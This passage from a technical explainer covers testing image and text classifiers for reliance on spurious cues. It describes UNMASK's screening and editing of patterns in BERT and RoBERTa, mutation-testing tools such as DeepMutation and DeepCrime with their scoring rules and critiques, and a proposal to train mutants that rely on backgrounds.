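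The statistical tests use the odds ratio, which divides the odds of a label among texts with the pattern by the odds of that label among texts without it. About 53 percent of the pairs with a negation in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28 percent of the others, which gives an odds ratio of 2.86. This ratio describes the data and does not measure the model's behavior.

### Screening on examples that break the pattern

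The next step looks at real examples where cue and label disagree, such as hypotheses that contain a negation but do not contradict the premise. If the model relies on negation, it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often for these than for pairs without a negation. Ravuru and Srivastava compare the two rates with a two-proportion test:

z = (rate with cue − rate without cue) / √(p · (1 − p) · (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

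Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, and p is the rate across both groups combined. Suppose the model answers "contradiction" for 30 of 200 non-contradictory pairs with a negation and for 40 of 800 without one. The rates are 15 and 5 percent, p is 0.07, and z is 0.10/0.020, or about 5. Their cut-off corresponds to a z of about 2.3, so negation exceeds it. With 12 errors in the first group instead of 30, z would be only about 0.6.

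All ten patterns passed this test on both BERT and its successor, RoBERTa, so the test filtered out none of them. Passing also doesn't prove that a model relies on a pattern, because sentences with a negation might be harder for other reasons.

### Editing the cue out

To separate a pattern's effect from that of the features that occur with it, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code that detects the pattern then checks that it is gone. A different language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited example without access to the original label, and the program rejects the edit if the two labels differ. A pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

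BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa six. These four show the range (the falls are apparently BERT's):

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average fall | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 points | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 points | yes | yes |
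| "Is" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 points | yes | no |
| "Always" or "every" in the premise, "never" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 points | no | no |

Shared words and negation are well-known weaknesses of models trained on this data, so the method found what it should have. Ravuru and Srivastava use the last row to argue that a model doesn't necessarily exploit a strong correlation in the data. The third row is better evidence for this, because RoBERTa's probability barely changed on those 78 pairs. In the last row, the probability fell nearly as much as it did for negation, and the pattern may have failed the test only because there were 27 pairs.

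Several patterns often occur in the same sentence, and GPT-4o removes them together, so the fall credited to each pattern is an upper limit on its effect. The code that checks the edits can also miss a pattern that a reader would notice. In one published example, the original hypothesis is that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, they "cannot" take it because the style is "unknown". The program treats the negation as gone because its list of negations includes "can't" but not "cannot".

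A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the original label. For the sentence pairs, 45 of 50 did, with a few small shifts in meaning such as "never" becoming "rarely". Even a few real label changes could lower a sound model's average probability for the original label. If one edit in ten turned an entailment into a neutral pair, and the model's probability for "entailment" fell from 0.9 to 0.1 on those pairs, the average would drop by 8 percentage points. The reviewer's doubtful cases were milder than that. RoBERTa's steady answers on the third pattern are also reassuring, because both models saw the same edits and a label change should have affected both.

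Another check used film reviews, where words such as "terrible" correlate strongly with negative reviews but also help make them negative. When GPT-4o replaced these words and kept the opinion, BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as exploited. Rewriting a text therefore doesn't by itself lower the model's confidence, at least for this task.

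For toxic online comments, UNMASK reported ten exploited patterns, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. The pattern with the largest effect, about 67 points, was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Like frames in the case of glasses, insults are surely relevant to the label, because they are part of what makes a comment toxic.

### Did retraining reduce the reliance?

Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns to build balanced training groups and tested the resulting models on data that UNMASK hadn't generated. On HANS, a test set designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, their best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4 to 65.0 percent. For toxic comments, they measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight identity groups. The lowest of these 16 figures rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, close to the 70.1 percent that other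 researchers had reached with training groups labelled by people.

They also repeated the edits on retrained models, which the Detect experiments did not do. Retraining only BERT's last layer reduced the average effect of removing a pattern by 62 percent. But on the sentence-pair task, the same retraining lowered accuracy on the worst group from 62.1 to 37.9 percent, so a model can react less to a cue without getting better at the task.

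### What real examples add to generated ones

Testing on real examples avoids several of the objections to Detect. People wrote and labelled the texts, so the texts and labels contain no errors from a generator or a learned judge. The cue must also correlate with the label in the training data, which rules out features that only make an input harder to read. An error rate over hundreds of examples shows how often the cue misleads the model, which a single pair can't show.

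For photographs, the equivalent would be to collect images of feeders without hummingbirds and count how often the classifier labels them "hummingbird", much as Neuhaus and colleagues did. This takes more work than testing text, because no short piece of code can find the feeders. UNMASK has a similar limit, since patterns like a text's topic or style are hard to write as rules.

Screening also needs examples that break the correlation. One in ten feeder photographs without a hummingbird would be plenty, but if the available data has none, the tester has to create them. The result then depends, again, on how cleanly the feeder can be cut out of a photograph.

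## Mutation testing and what surviving mutants show

Mutation testing puts deliberate faults into copies of the model and checks whether the test suite detects them. The test images stay the same, unlike in tests that remove a feeder or lower an eyebrow, which change the image and keep the model fixed. Mutation testing therefore requires no image editing, but testers must decide what should count as a fault in a trained network.

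### Faults from before and after training

*DeepMutation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed sixteen mutation operators, or kinds of change. Eight alter the training data or the training program, and the tester then retrains the network. The other eight alter an already trained network.

| Stage | Target | What the operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Data | duplicate, mislabel, delete, reorder or add noise to some pictures |
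| Before training | Training program | remove a layer, add a layer, or remove the function that a layer's neurons apply to their sums |
| After training | Weights | add a small random amount, or shuffle the weights leading into a neuron |
| After training | Neurons | block a neuron, reverse its sign, or swap it with another |
| After training | Layers | switch a layer off, add one, or remove its neurons' function |

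MuNN, which Shen and colleagues published in the same year, has five operators, and all of them work on a trained network.

Changes to a trained network can have very different effects. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (Lyons and Ghanbari, 2025) describes making three mutants for every neuron, one by changing its weights by 10 percent, one by setting them to zero and one by reversing their sign. In the cow network that relies on grass, raising the background weight by 10 percent, from 0.6 to 0.66, changes none of the four answers. Reversing its sign lowers the score of a cow on grass from 0.5 to −0.7, so the answer becomes "no cow".

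*DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) bases its 24 mutation operators on real faults made by developers, collected from online forums, code repositories and interviews. All the operators act before training. They introduce faults such as wrong labels, missing data, a learning rate that is too low and an unsuitable number of passes through the data.

### When does a suite kill a mutant?

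The simplest rule is that a suite kills a mutant if the mutant gets at least one picture wrong that the original gets right. Ma and colleagues found this too easy to satisfy, since a large suite nearly always contains such a picture. They count classes instead:

mutation score = classes killed, summed over all mutants / (mutants · classes)

A test suite kills a class of a mutant if the mutant misclassifies at least one picture of that class that the original network got right. Suppose there are ten classes and two mutants, and the suite kills four classes of one mutant and one class of the other. The score is 5/20, or 25 percent, whereas counting a mutant as killed if any of its classes is killed would give 100 percent. Ma and colleagues also discard mutants that misclassify more than 20 percent of the pictures the original got right, because they differ too much from the original.

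In a check of the score on digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, suites spread evenly over the classes scored higher every time than suites that took about 80 percent of their pictures from one class. This result is partly built in, because the score counts classes. The comparison also varied only the mix of classes, not the mix of backgrounds.

Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, so training the same program twice gives two networks that disagree on some pictures. A single answer could therefore change without any fault, but both rules assume that the fault caused the change.

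DeepCrime deals with this by training the original and the mutant 20 times each. As Riccio, Humbatova and colleagues (2021) explain in *DEEPMETIS*, the suite kills the mutant only if the two sets of accuracies differ significantly (p below 0.05) and the size of the difference is not negligible. An invented example with five trainings shows why this matters:

| Training | Original | Mutant A | Mutant B |
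|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| 3 | 96.8% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 95.4% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| Average | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

A tester who had only the fifth training run would see mutant A lose 0.8 points and count it as killed. Over all five runs, the averages differ by only 0.1 points, well within normal variation (p ≈ 0.6), so mutant A survives. Mutant B does worse than the original in every run, and the suite kills it.

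The statistical rule can also miss changes in behavior, because it compares only total accuracy. If a mutant misclassifies ten pictures of cows on beaches that the original got right, but gets ten other pictures right that the original got wrong, its accuracy is unchanged and it survives.

DeepCrime's mutation score also takes account of how severe a fault has to be before the suite notices it. A program searches for the mildest version of each fault that the suite can kill, and does the same with the training pictures as the suite:

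score for one operator = versions killed by both the suite and the training pictures / versions killed by the training pictures

In an example from Riccio and colleagues, a mutation operator deletes up to 99 percent of the training data. The training images kill the mutant once 10 percent of the data is deleted, but the test suite kills it only from 25 percent. The test suite's score is the range of deletions it detects divided by the range the training images detect, which is (0.99 − 0.25)/(0.99 − 0.10), or 0.83.

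This score counts only mutants that the training images can expose, on the assumption that a model is most sensitive to the data it learned from. Training images are poorly suited to exposing reliance on spurious features. If every cow in them stands on grass, a mutant that relies more on the grass and less on the cow still classifies them all correctly. The mutant is then left out of both the numerator and the denominator, so missing it doesn't lower the test suite's score.

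### What counts as the program?

In *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, Panichella and Liem (2021) doubt that much of this is mutation testing. They compare training to test-driven development, in which a programmer writes the tests first and then revises the program until it passes them. In this comparison, the training algorithm is the programmer, the network is the program, and the labelled training images are the tests. An operator that falsifies labels therefore changes the tests, whereas mutation testing should change only the program.

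On this view, only changes to a trained network clearly qualify, but some of those are unrealistic, since no training algorithm would duplicate a layer halfway through.

Their other objections concern two assumptions behind ordinary mutation testing. One is that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so small faults are the ones worth imitating. The other is that tests which catch small faults also catch most complex ones. Panichella and Liem point out that nobody knows what a small fault in a network is, because retraining alone can change a great many weights. They add that nobody can say a trained network is nearly correct, since good results on the test data don't guarantee that it behaves as people intended.

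Panichella and Liem also discuss biased data. A single example doesn't reveal biased data collection. Nothing is wrong with any one photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder, for instance. They conclude that such problems call for acceptance testing, which checks a finished system against what people need from it.

The best reply to the point about labels is that the mutation score measures only the test suite, which is separate from the training pictures. Retraining on altered data changes the program under test but not the test suite. As for the point about biased data, an operator that acts before training can change the make-up of the whole training set without having to put a fault into any single picture.

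Ma and colleagues answer doubts about realism by saying that they meant their operators only to measure the quality of test data, not to imitate human mistakes. This defence is weaker, because a test suite that kills mutants unlike any real fault may still miss real faults. Researchers can measure whether mutants behave like real faults.

The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that mutation testing uses the original model as the standard of correct behaviour, and a classifier that relies on the feeder is a bad standard however accurate it is.

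### Do mutants behave like real faults?

Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025), in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, compared mutants with 86 reproducible real faults. Of these, 67 were in training programs, such as a wrong choice of loss function, and 19 were in training data. For each fault, they mutated the corrected version with DeepCrime, which works before training, and with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that works after training. They used DeepMutation++ in a mild and a more aggressive setting, and trained every version five times.

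A picture's killing probability is the share of the five trainings in which the original gets it right and the altered version gets it wrong. The study compares these probabilities for a mutant and for the real fault:

coupling = sum of the smaller probabilities / sum of the mutant's probabilities

similarity = sum of the smaller probabilities / sum of the larger probabilities

Take three pictures:

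| Picture | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Coupling is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the pictures that kill the mutant mostly also reveal the fault. Similarity is 0.6/1.8, or 0.33, because the third picture reveals the fault but does not kill the mutant.

DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults and the highest median similarity for 64. These counts slightly overstate DeepCrime's lead because Ahmed and colleagues counted every tie in its favour. In their significance tests, which don't depend on how ties are counted, DeepCrime also did better than both settings of DeepMutation++ on both measures. Ahmed and colleagues also note that DeepCrime produced more of the exceptionally realistic mutants. This is less impressive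 because DeepCrime made a median of 153 mutants per fault, compared with 30 and 16 for the two settings of DeepMutation++, and a larger group tends to contain more extreme cases.

DeepCrime's mutants still differ a lot from real faults, though they are more realistic than DeepMutation++'s. Most of DeepCrime's operators had a median coupling above 0.5, but their median similarity was only about 0.15 to 0.25. A test suite that kills these mutants will detect some of a real fault's effects and miss many of the others.

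The results were worst for faults in the data, where coupling was lower and similarity stayed below 0.4. Spurious features also enter through the data, but these 19 faults were of other kinds, such as missing values, outliers and duplicates. In one of the program faults, the faulty and corrected versions both had perfect accuracy, which made every coupling and similarity zero. Reliance on grass would likewise leave accuracy unchanged on a suite in which every cow stands on grass. Ahmed and colleagues recommend looking beyond accuracy, at the model's confidence and its results for each class. Confidence might reveal a shift from cow to grass, but results for each class would not if the suite contains no exceptions.

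### Fewer mutants, and cheaper ones

Retraining makes the more realistic mutants slow to analyze. For one small digit network, an analysis with DeepCrime took more than 123 hours, against less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++. Lyons and Ghanbari tried two ways to speed up the analysis of mutants made after training. Changing groups of similar neurons together made it about 70 percent faster, but the mutation score was off by about 27 percent on average. Testing one representative from each group of similar mutants made it 35 percent faster, with an average error of 2 percent.

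Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, select the mutants worth training. They measure realism by the similarity score above, and add a measure of how hard a mutant is to kill:

resistance = (1 − average killing probability) · (1 − share of all mutants killed by the pictures that kill this one)

If 3 of 100 pictures always kill a mutant, and each of them kills a tenth of all mutants, the mutant's resistance is 0.97 · 0.9, or about 0.87. If 60 pictures kill it and each kills half of all mutants, its resistance is 0.4 · 0.5, or 0.2.

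Resistance and realism had no simple relation. In the three collections of faults used for the selection, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the mutants were above the median on both, and a quarter would be expected if the two measures were unrelated. Ahmed, Makedonski and colleagues kept the settings that most often did well on both and tried them on a fourth collection. The number of mutants fell from 4,939 to 2,194, but the share above both medians rose only from 22.1 to 26.6 percent, so the method mainly saves training time. A mutant that relied on a background would probably count as resistant, because only the few pictures that break the correlation could kill it.

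Another approach does without retraining. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, trained a second network to predict how a fault in the training program would have changed each weight. It learned from 19,161 pairs of originals and DeepCrime mutants, taken from 55 small classifiers. On 12 real faults, the median similarities were:

| Source of the mutants | Median similarity to the real fault |
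|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. The random changes came close to DeepCrime, so much of the resemblance may depend on the size of a change rather than on which weights it affects. Ahmed and colleagues also left out all operators that alter training data. Extending the method to spurious features would be difficult, because it works from the trained network and a description of the fault. Predicting how a correlation with grass would change the weights would also require information about which training pictures contain grass.

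### A high score on a model that relies on the feeder

A mutation score measures the quality of the test suite. In the worked example with two neurons, the suite scored 100 percent on a network that relied on the grass alone, and the same can happen with a large classifier. Suppose a classifier relies on feeders to recognize hummingbirds, and the tester blocks a neuron that responds to feeders. Many ordinary hummingbird pictures now get the wrong label, so the suite kills the mutant, and the suite's score rises because the classifier relies on feeders.

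The scoring also leaves out the most useful pictures. Ma and colleagues use only pictures that the original network classifies correctly, just as testers of ordinary code use only tests that the original program passes. This rule excludes the photograph of bees on a feeder, because the original network labels it "hummingbird".

For the same reason, a mutant that is better than the original can never die. Suppose the original is the cow network that relies on grass and the mutant is the sound one. The mutant answers correctly on all four pictures, so it never gets a picture wrong that the original gets right. It therefore survives every possible test suite, and the tester might set it aside as equivalent to the original even though it corrects the original's reliance on grass.

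### Training a mutant to rely on the background

A more promising use would be to create a mutant with the fault the tester is worried about. The tester would retrain the classifier on data in which a particular background is correlated with one class, then check whether the test suite distinguishes this mutant from the original. None of DeepCrime's 24 operators introduces such a correlation, and none of the mutation studies described here trained a mutant this way, so the idea is untested.

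Mutation testing can be applied to the two cow networks by treating the sound network as the original and the one that relies on grass as the mutant. A suite with only a picture of a cow on grass and a picture with neither cow nor grass can't kill the mutant, because both networks answer correctly. Adding a picture of a cow without grass kills it, because the original answers "cow" and the mutant answers "no cow". A suite that doesn't kill this mutant would also miss the same reliance on grass if it arose naturally. Riccio and colleagues similarly take surviving DeepCrime mutants as a sign that the suite would miss real faults of the same kind.

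Existing mutation operators come fairly close to planting a spurious correlation in the training data. DeepMutation can add noise to the training pictures of a single class, so noise could become a cue for that class, although Ma and colleagues intended the operator to imitate poor data. DeepCrime can delete a share of the training data. If it deleted only pictures of cows that are not on grass, cows and grass would be correlated in the remaining data. The tester could then gradually increase the share of these pictures deleted and record the share at which the test suite first detects the mutant.

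The dog pictures of Spawrious would suit a trial. Experimenters could train the original model on every pairing of breed and background equally often, and the mutant on data in which each breed has its own background in 97 percent of the pictures. They would first confirm that the mutant had learned the background cue. They would also need a control mutant trained on the same number of pictures, with as many removed as for the first mutant, but at random across all pairings. If the suite killed both mutants, it might be reacting to missing data in general rather than to the correlation.

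DeepCrime's rule would need to change, because overall accuracy can hide the effect. Suppose a suite has 1,000 pictures, 30 of them with unusual pairings. The original gets 27 of the 30 right and the mutant gets 21, and they do equally well on the rest. Accuracy then falls by 0.6 points, which would be easy to detect with 20 trainings of each if accuracy normally varied by about 0.25 points. With only 3 unusual pictures, the expected fall is 0.06 points and the mutant would probably survive. Comparing accuracy separately for usual and unusual pairings would make the test more sensitive, although 3 pictures are few for any comparison.

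Experimenters could also use such mutants to grade metamorphic relations, without labeling the follow-up pictures. In the cow example, the relation that removes the grass would kill the mutant, but the one that removes the cow and allows lower certainty would not. With mutants for many different backgrounds, experimenters could measure how often each relation misses a known reliance. They could also evaluate coverage by checking whether test suites with higher coverage kill more of these mutants.

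If a test suite fails to kill a mutant, the tester needs new pictures. DeepMetis, a program by Riccio and colleagues, generates inputs that the original network handles correctly and a mutant does not. It increased the suites' ability to kill mutants by 63 percent on average. When the researchers withheld one mutant during the search, the enlarged suite still killed it 82 percent of the time. That success may not carry over to backgrounds, because a picture of a cow on a beach exposes reliance on grass but not on fences. DeepMetis also changes only what its input model describes, such as the curves of a handwritten digit, so it would need an input model that can change the ground under a cow.

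The choice of cue also affects how easily a test suite kills the mutant. If the experimenters put a white square on every seven in the training data, the mutant may fail on ordinary sevens, which have no square. Any ordinary suite would then kill it, even one that could never expose reliance on a natural background. A cue that already occurs in the test pictures, such as grass, avoids this problem, but someone has to suspect it and know which pictures contain it.

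The proposal also depends on having an original model that doesn't already rely on the cue. If nearly every cow in the developer's data stands on grass, deleting the few exceptions changes little. The original and the mutant then both fail on pictures of cows on beaches, so the mutant survives even if the suite contains many of them. Before concluding from a surviving mutant that the suite is inadequate, the tester has to check how the original does on those pictures.
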